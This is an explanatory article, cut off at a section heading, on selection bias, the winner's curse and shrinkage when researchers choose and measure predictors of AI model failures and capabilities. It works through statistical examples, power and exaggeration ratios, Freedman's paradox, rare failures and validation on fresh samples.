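# Selection bias and shrinkage in estimated predictors of AI failures and capabilities

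## What is a predictor of AI failure or capability, and how is one chosen?

A predictor is a measurable feature associated with an AI system's failures or capabilities. The feature can belong to a prompt (the text a user sends to a model), to a task, to a model's internal activity while it computes an answer, or to a model as a whole. Developers and outside evaluators look for predictors because they can't test a system on everything people will later ask of it. For example, if a model really does fail more often on prompts that contain a negation, its developer can test more of those prompts or add training examples that contain negations.

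Researchers usually find predictors by measuring many candidate features on one dataset and keeping those with the strongest link to the outcome. This tends to bring real predictors to the top of the list, but the measured links are, on average, stronger than the true ones. This overstatement is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. When the selected features are measured again on new data, their links to the outcome are weaker on average, which is called shrinkage.

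A predictor is a claim about a whole class of inputs, not a single example. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between failure modes and failure cases in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. A single prompt on which a chatbot invents a legal citation is a failure case. The claim that the chatbot invents citations more often when the question names a judge is a failure mode, and it can be false even if every example that suggested it is genuine.

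### Three kinds of predictor

Some predictors are properties of the prompt or task, such as how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ran AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Models completed a task less often the longer it took a person, and the logarithm of that time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in average success. The paper also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones.

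A second kind of predictor comes from inside the model. A language model contains a very large number of neurons, units that each compute a number as the model processes text. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity correlates with hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They asked a model trivia questions ten times each and collected 1,000 examples that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the words of the answer, then fitted a regression with a penalty that drives most neurons' weights to zero. Typically fewer than one neuron in a thousand had a positive weight, and those are the "H-Neurons" of the title.

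The third kind of predictor is an attribute of a whole model. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, catalogued 92 openly available language models by their architecture (the number of layers, for instance) and the composition of their training data, and used these attributes to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. For example, models whose training text contained more than about 20–25% computer code did better on a programming test and worse on several tests of ordinary language.

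The unit of observation differs from one kind of predictor to the next, which affects the statistics. A study of prompts can have thousands of observations, and researchers can write more. Gao and colleagues had 2,000 examples but far more candidate neurons. Liu and colleagues had 92 models, and researchers can't readily produce another 92.

### From a list of candidates to a reported effect

Researchers normally search for predictors by listing candidates, measuring how well each one predicts the outcome, keeping the strongest, and reporting how strong they are.

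Lists of candidate predictors come from several places. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) computes 35 features from the text of each prompt, including its length, punctuation, negations and apparent misspellings. In a search through a model's neurons, the architecture determines the list. Researchers can also ask a language model for candidates. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) instructs the model to propose specific features of the text that separate the questions an AI gets wrong from those it gets right, and one version of the instructions allows any number of hypotheses. Adding a candidate takes almost no effort, so lists get long.

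The third step also varies. A researcher may keep the top ten features, every feature that passes a statistical test, or those that a penalised regression retains. Liu and colleagues began with model size and amount of training data, then repeatedly added the attribute that most reduced the error in predicting benchmark scores, until the gain became negligible.

A problem arises at the fourth step if the researcher reports the figure from the second, because the same sample was then used both to choose the features and to measure their strength. A feature that looked strong by chance in that sample was more likely to be kept, and the researcher then reports the same inflated measurement. Liu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in their own work, since noisy estimates among the results available to them are more likely to look large and so to be emphasised. They adjusted some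 of their estimated architectural effects for this, and trained small new models to check two of the patterns in training data.

Using two samples keeps the choice of predictors separate from their measurement. A researcher chooses predictors on the discovery sample, then measures the chosen ones again on the validation sample, which is independent data that played no part in the choice. Madras and colleagues evaluate discovery methods this way. Once a method has produced its list of behaviours, they give the model 100 fresh queries for each behaviour and test whether the behaviour appears again.

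Some predictors are chosen without a search. For example, others had proposed human working time as a measure of AI ability before Kwa and colleagues measured the link between the two, so selection could have inflated that link only slightly.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 2,000 prompts, and the model fails on 20% of them. The evaluator also has a list of 200 yes/no features, such as "contains a negation" or "mentions a date". Each feature is present in 1,000 of the prompts and absent from the other 1,000.

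The *effect* of a feature is the failure rate with it minus the failure rate without it. If the model fails on 22% of prompts that contain a negation and on 18% of the rest, the effect is 4 percentage points. (The word "effect" is customary and doesn't imply that negations cause the failures.)

Chance alone will produce some difference even for a feature that has nothing to do with failure. Treat each prompt as a draw that comes up "fail" with probability 0.2. A thousand such draws give 200 failures on average, but 190 or 212 would surprise nobody. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error in an estimate. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the squared standard error is $p(1-p)/n$, and for a difference between two independent groups the squared errors add:

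$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} = \sqrt{0.00032} \approx 0.018$$

So each of the 200 measured effects comes with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Estimates from real data are usually less precise than this. If only a tenth of the prompts have the feature, one side of the comparison has just 200 prompts, and the standard error rises to about 3.0 points. When failures are rare, the standard error can also be large relative to the failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater tested 5,694 safety prompts on two small models, one of which gave an unsafe response 7.5% of the time and the other 0.63%. For a feature present in half of those prompts, with one response per prompt, the same formula gives standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.2 points, and the second is a third of that model's failure rate. The formula also assumes that prompts are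 independent, but those 5,694 prompts fall into only 314 groups by intent and category. Prompts with a common purpose will tend to fail together, which would make the true standard errors larger.

Chance affects the model's answers as well as the choice of prompts. With five responses to each prompt, the first of the two models gave at least one unsafe answer on 771 prompts. In a separate run with 150 responses to each, it did so on 1,554, but its overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed (from 7.50% to 7.54%). A failure rate over thousands of prompts can therefore be quite stable even though the results of a few runs on a single prompt depend heavily on chance.

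A *significance test* is used to judge whether an estimate is too large to attribute to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature had no effect, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. In the example, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, from zero in either direction.

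That convention limits how often any one useless feature passes, but several can still pass when someone tests a list of 200. If no feature on the list had any effect, about 10 would pass. Suppose 10 features each have a true effect of 5 points and the other 190 have none. About 8 of the 10 would pass, along with 9 or 10 of the 190, so more than half of the findings would be false. Statisticians call the expected share of announced findings that are false the *false discovery rate*.

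The figure of 8 out of 10 comes from the *power* of the test, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given true size. With a standard error of 1.8 points, a feature with a true effect of 5 points has about an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true effect of 2 points has about a 20% chance. The second feature can pass only if luck raises its estimate to 3.5 or more (or, very rarely, pushes it below minus 3.5).

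This leads to *regression to the mean*. Each estimate is the sum of a true effect and a chance error, and a ranking sorts features by that sum. Suppose two features both have a true effect of 2 points. In the discovery sample, one gets an error of +3 and the other an error of −3, so the evaluator sees effects of 5 points and −1 point and keeps the first feature. On new prompts, both features get new errors, which average zero, so the expected estimate for each is 2 points. On average, the first estimate falls and the second rises, though the true effects haven't changed. The evaluator is likely to retest only the first feature, so people mostly see the fall. Its average size depends on the standard error, the number of candidates and the size of the true effects.

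### Where the idea came from

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1880s, in data on the heights of parents and their children. By the early 1930s psychologists had found a closely related effect in their work on tests. When they combined several measurements into one score, with weights chosen to fit one group's outcomes as closely as possible, the score predicted outcomes less well in the next group. They called this drop the shrinkage of the multiple correlation.

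The phrase "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on the offshore fields they had won. A field is worth about the same to every bidder, but each has to estimate its value, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winning one is probably too high. A company that understands this bids below its estimate.

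Geneticists adopted the term "winner's curse" when they began to scan the genome for variants associated with a disease or trait. A scan may cover close to a million variants, and researchers report those that pass a very strict threshold (commonly a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸). The reported effects tend to be smaller in the next study. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, credit Göring and colleagues with first pointing out the problem for genome-wide scans. Göring's group held that only an independent sample could give an accurate estimate. Forde and colleagues also describe a consequence stressed by the geneticist Garner, which is that researchers used the inflated estimates to decide how large a follow-up study to run, made it too small, and then failed to replicate the finding. An evaluator could easily make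 the same mistake in the worked example. If they believe the effect is 5 points, they will think 2,000 new prompts give an 80% chance of confirming it, but if the true effect is 2 points, the chance is 20%.

Several papers have brought the term "winner's curse" into AI evaluation, where the winner is often the model or prompt that did best in a comparison. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with benchmarks that researchers use adaptively. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) covers language model leaderboards and cites the auction and genetics literature. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) defines inflation as the score on the data used for selection minus the accuracy on held-out data.

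### Two words with two meanings

"Shrinkage" can mean either the drop in an estimated effect when it is measured again on new data or a correction that an analyst makes in anticipation of that drop. If a feature shows an effect of 6 points in the discovery sample and 3 in the validation sample, the observed shrinkage is 3 points. A *shrinkage estimator* makes the correction before anyone has collected new data, by pulling the raw estimate towards zero or towards the average of a group. For example, an analyst might judge that half of the 6 points is probably luck and report 3. If the correction is about right, the reported effects should show little further decline on average when retested.

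"Selection bias" needs more care, because in much of statistics it means that a sample doesn't represent the population of interest. Liu and colleagues mention a case of this: their 92 models are all ones that developers chose to release openly, and models that developers keep private may differ. Kwa and colleagues say that software engineering and machine learning dominate their tasks, and that none of the tasks requires working with other people. These are problems with *which units* entered the study. The selection bias of the winner's curse concerns *which features* a researcher kept after looking at the results, and it would arise even in a perfectly random sample of all prompts. (Geneticists sometimes divide it further, into a bias from ranking many candidates and a bias from applying a threshold. Both have the same source, and one name can serve for the two.)

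The remedies also differ. Testing the evaluator's best feature on two thousand new prompts from the same benchmark would show how much of its measured performance was luck, but it wouldn't help if the benchmark's prompts differ from the ones users write.

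## Why does choosing a predictor inflate its estimated effect?

An estimated effect $b$ is the true effect $\beta$ plus a chance error $\varepsilon$:

$$b = \beta + \varepsilon$$

The true effect is the difference in failure rates that the evaluator would find with unlimited prompts. The estimate $b$ is *unbiased* if $\varepsilon$ averages zero over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn.

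Suppose the evaluator reports the feature only when $b$ is above some cut-off $t$. This happens exactly when $\varepsilon$ is above $t - \beta$, so the reported estimates have the average

$$E[b \mid b > t] = \beta + E[\varepsilon \mid \varepsilon > t - \beta]$$

The last term is positive. All the errors together average zero, and the cut-off removes the lowest ones, so the rest average more than zero. The measurement is still unbiased over all samples, but the evaluator now reports only some of them.

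If 1,000 evaluators each draw their own 2,000 prompts and test the same feature, whose true effect is 2 points, their estimates will average 2 points. About 200 of them will get a significant positive result, and their estimates will average 4.5 points, while the other 800 will average about 1.4. If only those 200 evaluators publish, readers will believe the effect is more than twice its real size, even though nobody made an error.

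### Keeping the features that pass a test

The figure of 4.5 comes from a standard formula for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with its lower part cut off. If the estimate has standard error $s$, then

$$E[b \mid b > t] = \beta + s\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{t-\beta}{s}$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $1-\Phi(a)$ is the area under it to the right of $a$. In the running example $s$ is 1.79 points and the cut-off for significance is $1.96 \times 1.79 = 3.51$ points. With a true effect of 2 points:

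$$a = \frac{3.51 - 2}{1.79} = 0.84, \qquad \frac{\phi(0.84)}{1-\Phi(0.84)} = \frac{0.280}{0.200} = 1.40$$

The 0.200 in the denominator is the power. The average significant estimate is $2 + 1.79 \times 1.40 = 4.5$ points, which is 2.25 times the true effect. Significant results in the wrong direction are so rare here (about one in 200) that including them would not visibly change these figures.

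Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this number the *exaggeration ratio*, which is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The same calculation for other true effects, with the same 2,000 prompts, gives the following:

| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
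| 0 | 5% | 4.2 | undefined |
| 1 | 9% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 39% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 5.6 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 99% | 8.0 | 1.00 |

The third column barely changes over most of this range. When a feature passes the significance test, the evaluator should expect an estimate of about 4.5 points whether the true effect is 0, 1 or 3 points. These features differ much more in how often they pass, but an evaluator with one sample sees each of them pass or fail only once.

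Gelman and Carlin note that the overestimate is small at 80% power and becomes a problem below about 50%. When power is under 50%, the significance cut-off is higher than the true effect, so a significant estimate can't be correct. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from psychology comparing two groups of 33 people, where the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. Only differences above 0.49 reach significance, the power is 13%, and the exaggeration ratio is 3.11. At exactly 50% power, significant estimates are on average about 1.4 times the true effect, according to *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016).

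When power is very low, the direction of the effect becomes unreliable too. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a case from Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, where significant estimates average 9.7 times the true effect and 24% of them have the wrong sign. *Refiltering hypothesis tests* gives about 20% for the same power. The two figures are compatible because power can't fall below 5% in a test at the 5% significance level, and near that minimum even a difference hidden by rounding (5.7% against 6.0%) changes the share of wrong signs considerably.

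All of these calculations require the true effect, which the evaluator doesn't know. Gelman and Carlin recommend using a plausible value from outside the study, since the study's own estimate is the number in doubt, but people may disagree about what is plausible. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on Daniel Lakens's blog, quotes Gelman as valuing these calculations mainly for their rhetorical use in designing studies and interpreting results, and contrasts this with the firmer recommendation in the 2014 paper. This seems a fair limit on using the exaggeration ratio to judge a single finding, but the ratio still describes what happens on average.

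For a long time the link between power and exaggeration rested on simulations. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, supplied a proof, for any unbiased and normally distributed estimate with a known standard error. They show that the exaggeration ratio depends only on the true effect divided by the standard error, and that it falls as this quotient rises. Power rises with the same quotient:

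$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{|\beta|}{s} - 1.96\right) + 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{|\beta|}{s} + 1.96\right)$$

So higher power always means less exaggeration. They also prove that, for a given true effect and standard error, a stricter cut-off means more.

Their second result concerns 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors on either side of an estimate and should contain the true value in 95% of samples. When power is 50% or less, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the running example, they contain it about 87% of the time for a feature with a true effect of 2 points and 64% of the time for one with a true effect of 1 point. For a feature with no effect, they never contain it, because an estimate is significant only when its interval excludes zero, which is the true value. The problem disappears just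 above 50% power, and for the 5-point feature the intervals contain the true value about 97% of the time. Printing an interval beside each selected feature therefore gives readers little protection when power is low, which is when they need it most.

Medical trials give an idea of how common low power is in practice. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They couldn't observe any trial's true effect, but each trial's estimate divided by its standard error equals the true effect divided by that standard error, plus noise of known size. Removing the noise from the spread of these values across all the trials therefore leaves the spread of the true quotients. The estimated median power was 0.13. Significant results from trials with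 that power overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

Most such trials are designed to have 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that doctors would consider worthwhile, but many treatments have smaller effects. The figure of 2.9 also describes a trial in the middle of the whole collection. Trials that reach significance tend to have more power, and a result that only just reaches it typically overstates the effect by a factor of about 1.7. It's hard to say how well either number applies to predictors of AI failure. A trial usually tests one treatment that someone had reason to believe in, whereas a list of candidate features can be mostly guesswork, so the test of a typical candidate may well have even less power.

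In language model evaluation, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives the corresponding calculation for comparisons of two models' accuracy. The exaggeration grows as the test set gets smaller and as the models get closer in accuracy. It also grows when the models agree on fewer items, because each item that only one of them gets right adds noise to the difference.

#### A whole list at once

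When a list mixes real and useless features, selection inflates its average estimated effect more than it inflates the estimates for the real features alone. In the earlier list of 10 features with a true effect of 5 points and 190 with none, the 8 or so real features that pass have estimates averaging 5.6 points, and the 9 or 10 useless ones have estimates averaging 4.2 points in size. Across all the features that pass, the estimates average 4.8 points in size, while the true effects average 2.3. The estimates for the real features are only 13% too high, but the average effect across the whole list will be about half as large on new prompts as it was when measured.

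A stricter test removes most of the useless features but exaggerates the estimates for the real ones more. The commonly used Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 200, so each feature must reach a p-value of 0.00025. This raises the cut-off from 3.5 points to 6.6. Almost no useless features pass, but only about 2 of the 10 real ones do, and their estimates average 7.5 points when the true effect is 5. The exaggeration ratio for real features rises from 1.13 to 1.5. Geneticists routinely face this problem because they use very strict thresholds. The stricter test is probably worth using when the main aim is to avoid false leads. The surviving estimates can't show how much a feature matters at either cut-off.

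### Keeping the top of a ranking

Many searches have no cut-off, and the researcher simply keeps the feature with the highest estimate. The bias survives, and a short proof shows why. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for a decision-maker who picks the option with the best estimated value (the "optimizer" of the title). Let $w$ be the winner, the feature with the highest estimate, and let $m$ be the feature with the largest true effect. Then

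$$b_w - \beta_w \;\ge\; b_w - \beta_m \;\ge\; b_m - \beta_m$$

The first step holds because no true effect is larger than $\beta_m$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $b_w$. Feature $m$ is the same in every sample, so its error, on the right, averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, therefore averages zero or more. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, so the errors can otherwise have any distribution and can be correlated.

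The size of the bias does depend on such details. The simplest case is 200 independent features that are all useless and all have the same standard error. The chance that one of them stays below $x$ standard errors is $\Phi(x)$, so the chance that all of them do is $\Phi(x)^{200}$. This equals one half at $x = 2.70$, which makes 2.70 standard errors the median result for the best feature. The mean is a little higher:

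$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 200\,\Phi(x)^{199}\,\phi(x)\,dx \approx 2.75$$

If each estimate has a standard error of 1.79 points, the largest estimated effect among 200 useless features should be about 4.9 points, or about 5.3 if the evaluator ranks by size and ignores direction. Both are well above the 3.5 points that count as significant for a single feature.

The bias grows slowly with the length of the list. In units of the standard error, it is 0.56 for the better of two equal candidates, 1.03 for the best of four and 1.54 for the best of ten. It reaches 2.75 at 200 and only 3.85 at 10,000. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove an upper limit that makes the pattern clear. For $K$ independent candidates with equal standard errors, and errors no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution's,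 the bias is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ standard errors. (This is a loose limit, 3.26 for 200 candidates.)

Sample size affects the bias more directly than the number of features does, because the bias is proportional to the standard error. Halving the list to 100 features lowers the expected largest estimated effect among useless features from 4.9 points to 4.5. Keeping all 200 features but using 8,000 prompts instead of 2,000 lowers it to about 2.5.

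Ranking by raw effect also favours the features measured least precisely. Suppose half of the 200 useless features occur in half of the prompts, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and the other half occur in a tenth of the prompts, with a standard error of 3.0. The largest estimated effect should be about 4.5 points in the first group and about 7.5 in the second. The top of the list will consist almost entirely of uncommon features, only because their estimates are noisier. Dividing each effect by its standard error before ranking removes this advantage, but the top feature's estimated effect will still be inflated.

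Usually the candidates aren't all useless, and part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for that part, under the assumption that true effects and errors both follow normal distributions. Leave aside any error that all the candidates share. If the true effects have variance $\tau^2$ across candidates and each estimate has error variance $s^2$, the expected real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

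$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

For instance, if true effects typically differ from their average by 1 point and errors by 1.8, only about a quarter of the lead is real. (Some of the corrections in a later section use the same fraction.)

The paper also checked the formula against real data. Language models wrote several new versions of their own instructions, and the version that scored best on a small selection set was then scored again on other items. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the formula's prediction by 6.4 percentage points on average. When the selection set had 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The formula overestimated the real share where a few versions were catastrophically bad, because those versions raised the variance of the true effects without making the good versions easier to tell apart.

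That study also shows how ranking and a threshold can combine. A self-improvement loop typically accepts a change if it beats the current version at all, so the threshold is a measured gain of zero. If a single change truly lowers performance by one standard error but chance makes it look like an improvement, the loop records progress while performance falls. In such cases, the measured gain exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average.

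### Related candidates and near-ties

Real candidate predictors are rarely independent. "Contains a date" and "contains a number" describe many of the same prompts, so if the prompts with dates happen to fail unusually often in one sample, both features look strong. Shared errors like this reduce selection bias. Suppose two predictors are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chooser will pick it. If the errors are always identical, the two estimates are the same, so the chosen one is too high only half the time and is right on average.

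In the self-improvement study's model, each candidate's error has a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and only the candidates' own errors add to the bias. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner of 200 useless features has an expected estimated effect of $\sqrt{0.5} \times 4.9$, or about 3.5 points. In the experiments with rewritten instructions, the candidates' own errors made up roughly 44% to 60% of the total variance.

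A list of prompt features is more likely to contain clusters of near-duplicates than to have one error shared by every feature. As an extreme case, if the 200 features were really 20 features under ten names each, the top feature would show about 3.3 points, the same as the best of 20. An evaluator can easily mistake ten related features that all come out strong for ten pieces of evidence, though one run of luck in one group of prompts would produce all ten results.

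The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. When all the true effects are equal, the feature with the greatest error wins, and no winner's error can be greater than that. When some features are truly better than others, one of them may win with a smaller error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are a distance $\Delta$ apart, measured in standard errors. The winner's expected overstatement is 0.85 standard errors when $\Delta$ is zero, 0.54 when it is 1, 0.21 when it is 2 and 0.07 when it is 3. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a $\Delta$ of 1 because of a mistake in the simulation, so near-ties remain a problem over a wider range than that figure indicated.

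Near-ties also affect lists that contain good predictors. In the running example, ten features have a true effect of 5 points. The largest estimate among those ten should be about $5 + 1.54 \times 1.79$, or 7.8 points. The evaluator will almost certainly have picked a real predictor but will still overstate its effect by more than half.

Both influences also affect leaderboards of whole models. *SOTA or Luck?* examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2% of tasks solved, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the leader's score would be inflated by around 4.9 points. Repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the entries gave an estimate of 0.9 points for the actual inflation. The estimate is lower because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders,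 and because all entries attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

### Regressions on the attributes of whole models

When the predictors are attributes of whole models, researchers usually fit them all in one regression and judge it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. $R^2$ can be high even when none of the attributes is related to the outcome.

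Suppose an evaluator regresses the benchmark scores of 100 models on 50 irrelevant attributes. After the regression fits the average score, the scores can still vary in 99 independent directions, and each attribute lets the regression fit one more of them exactly. Because the attributes are irrelevant, these directions are random, and each accounts for 1/99 of the remaining variation on average. The expected $R^2$ is therefore $50/99$, or about one half. With $k$ irrelevant attributes and $n$ models, it is close to $k/n$.

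An informed reader wouldn't be misled at this stage. The standard test of the whole regression accounts for the 50 attributes and would usually find no significant relationship, and only two or three attributes would pass an individual test at the 5% level. The results become misleading when the evaluator drops the attributes that look unimportant and refits the regression with the rest.

Suppose they keep every attribute with a p-value below 0.25. That leaves about 12 of the 50, the ones with the strongest chance links to the scores. If the attributes are uncorrelated with each other, these 12 account for about 72% of the variance that the full regression explained, so the second regression has an $R^2$ of about 0.36. Twelve irrelevant attributes chosen in advance would have reached only about 0.12. The standard test compares 0.36 with 0.12 without adjusting for the 38 discarded attributes,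 and gives a p-value below 0.001. Four or five of the 12 attributes are now also individually significant at the 5% level.

The statistician David Freedman described this problem, now called *Freedman's paradox*, in 1983, using 100 rows of random numbers and 50 random predictors. He concluded that uncritical use of standard methods will produce models that seem to explain a lot when they explain nothing. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson ran a smaller version in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2009), with 40 rows and 20 random predictors. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time.

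They then gave one predictor a weak but real link to the outcome, with a slope of 0.05, alongside seven irrelevant ones. When the procedure selected that predictor, its estimated slope averaged 0.168, more than three times its true value. This is the same threshold effect, now in a regression. They say that stepwise selection is only an example, and that most methods would produce much the same bias if they pick a single best model from a small sample and draw conclusions from it alone.

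Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman), in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*, suggest that selecting variables becomes risky at about one candidate for every four observations. They found the problem more serious for logistic regression, the usual method for yes/no outcomes. Liu and colleagues had 92 models, so by this rule a search through more than about 23 attributes would be risky. The count has to include every attribute tried, but papers often list only the ones they kept. Searches through neurons far exceed this limit. With more candidates than examples, an ordinary regression could fit the discovery sample perfectly whatever the outcome was, which is one reason Gao and colleagues used a penalty.

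### Rare failures

A model that fails on 20% of prompts gives the evaluator 400 failures to study among 2,000 prompts. Many failures that matter for safety are much rarer. Suppose the rate is 1%, with everything else the same. The standard error for a feature present in half of the prompts is now

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000} + \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

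or 0.44 points. That is a quarter of its earlier size, which sounds like an improvement. But the failure rate has fallen to a twentieth, so the standard error has gone from 9% of the failure rate to 44%. Relative precision depends on the number of failures far more than on the number of prompts, and this evaluator has only about 20 failures.

With 20 failures, the smallest significant imbalance is 15 failures with the feature and 5 without it, so any feature that passes the test will seem to make failure at least three times as likely. A 14 to 6 split doesn't pass, even though 14 is more than double 6.

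The 2-point effect in the original example meant failure rates of 21% and 19%. An effect of the same relative strength here means rates of 1.05% and 0.95%, a true difference of 0.1 points. Power falls from 20% to under 6%, significant estimates average about ten times the true effect, and roughly a quarter of them have the wrong sign. Even the strong feature, which had a 5-point effect in the original example, now has about 9% power and an exaggeration ratio above 4. A feature that truly doubles the failure rate does better, but it still has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, and when it does, its estimated effect will be about 1.7 times the true one.

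Ranking the features works no better, because the best of 200 useless features will typically occur in about 16 of the 20 failures, which makes failure look four times as likely when the feature is present. To match the relative precision of the original example, the evaluator would need almost 25 times as many prompts, or about 50,000.

Gelman and Carlin discuss a similar published finding, that attractive parents have more daughters. The survey had nearly 3,000 respondents and showed a difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. But known influences on the sex ratio at birth rarely change it by more than about 1 point, so the sample, though large enough for many purposes, was much too small for this one. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.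 If the true difference were 0.3 points, the average overstatement would be 25-fold.

The figures for the 1% failure rate assume that the feature occurs in half of the prompts. If it occurs in only 200 of the 2,000, the evaluator should expect 2 failures among them, which is too few for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. About one useless feature in 20 will have 5 or more failures by chance. Among 200 such features, the most extreme will usually have 6 or 7, so it will appear to triple the failure rate. The same problem arises with Broadwater and Broadwater's safer model, because one response to each of their prompts would yield only about 36 failures for a search through 35 features.

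## What does a fresh sample reveal, and what else can shrink an effect?

An evaluator can escape this bias by measuring the chosen predictor again on prompts that played no part in the choice. Write the new estimate as $b' = \beta + \varepsilon'$. The error $\varepsilon'$ comes from new prompts, so it is independent of the old estimate $b$, and the fact that $b$ passed a cut-off carries no information about it:

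$$E[b' \mid b > t] = \beta + E[\varepsilon' \mid b > t] = \beta + E[\varepsilon'] = \beta$$

This holds no matter how many features the evaluator searched. In the running example, features that pass the test and have a true effect of 2 points have an average estimated effect of 4.5 points in the discovery sample and 2 points in the validation sample. For features that pass but have no true effect, the average estimate in the validation sample is zero.

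The evaluator has to fix everything about the predictor before looking at the new data, including its definition, its expected direction, the grader and the rules for excluding prompts. If "contains a negation" does badly on the new prompts and the evaluator changes it to "contains a negation in the first sentence", the new prompts become part of the discovery sample.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true effect. With another 2,000 prompts the standard error is again 1.8 points, so the new estimate for a 2-point feature could easily fall anywhere between −1.5 and 5.5. Some selected features will look stronger the second time. If a feature has power $p$ in each of two equal samples, both estimates pass the cut-off with probability $p^2$, and the second is larger in half of those cases. Given that the first passed, the chance that the second is larger is therefore $p/2$, which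 is 10% for the 2-point feature and 40% for the 5-point one. Even when power is close to 100% and there is almost no exaggeration, about half of all retests give a lower estimate, so a single lower retest is weak evidence of selection bias.

### Selecting a second time

The bias returns if the evaluator selects again among the validated results. Suppose they retest many features whose true effect is 2 points and report only those that are significant again. The second filter inflates the new estimates just as the first inflated the old ones. Readers would see an average estimate of 4.5 points in both samples and conclude that nothing had shrunk. To prevent this, the evaluator can report the validation estimate for every feature they retested, including those that were not significant, or measure the final choice on a third sample.

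Machine learning competitions have the same problem. Contestants submit predictions, see a score and use it to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (2015) points out that this makes the scores biased. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, therefore calculates public scores on one part of the test data and the final ranking on a separate, private part. That protects the final ranking, though the public scores can still be too high.

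Journals can apply the second filter even if the researcher doesn't. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined genome scans for measurable human traits and found that papers in higher-impact journals tended to replicate more of their findings than the papers' statistical power could explain. They interpreted this as publication bias.

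Pooling the two samples also brings back part of the bias. For the 2-point feature, the pooled estimate averages 3.25 points, halfway between 4.5 and 2. Palmer and Pe'er say geneticists often pool because it gives the most power to detect a real link. That is a fair reason to pool when testing whether a link exists, but the pooled figure shouldn't be used to estimate the link's size.

### Measuring the fall

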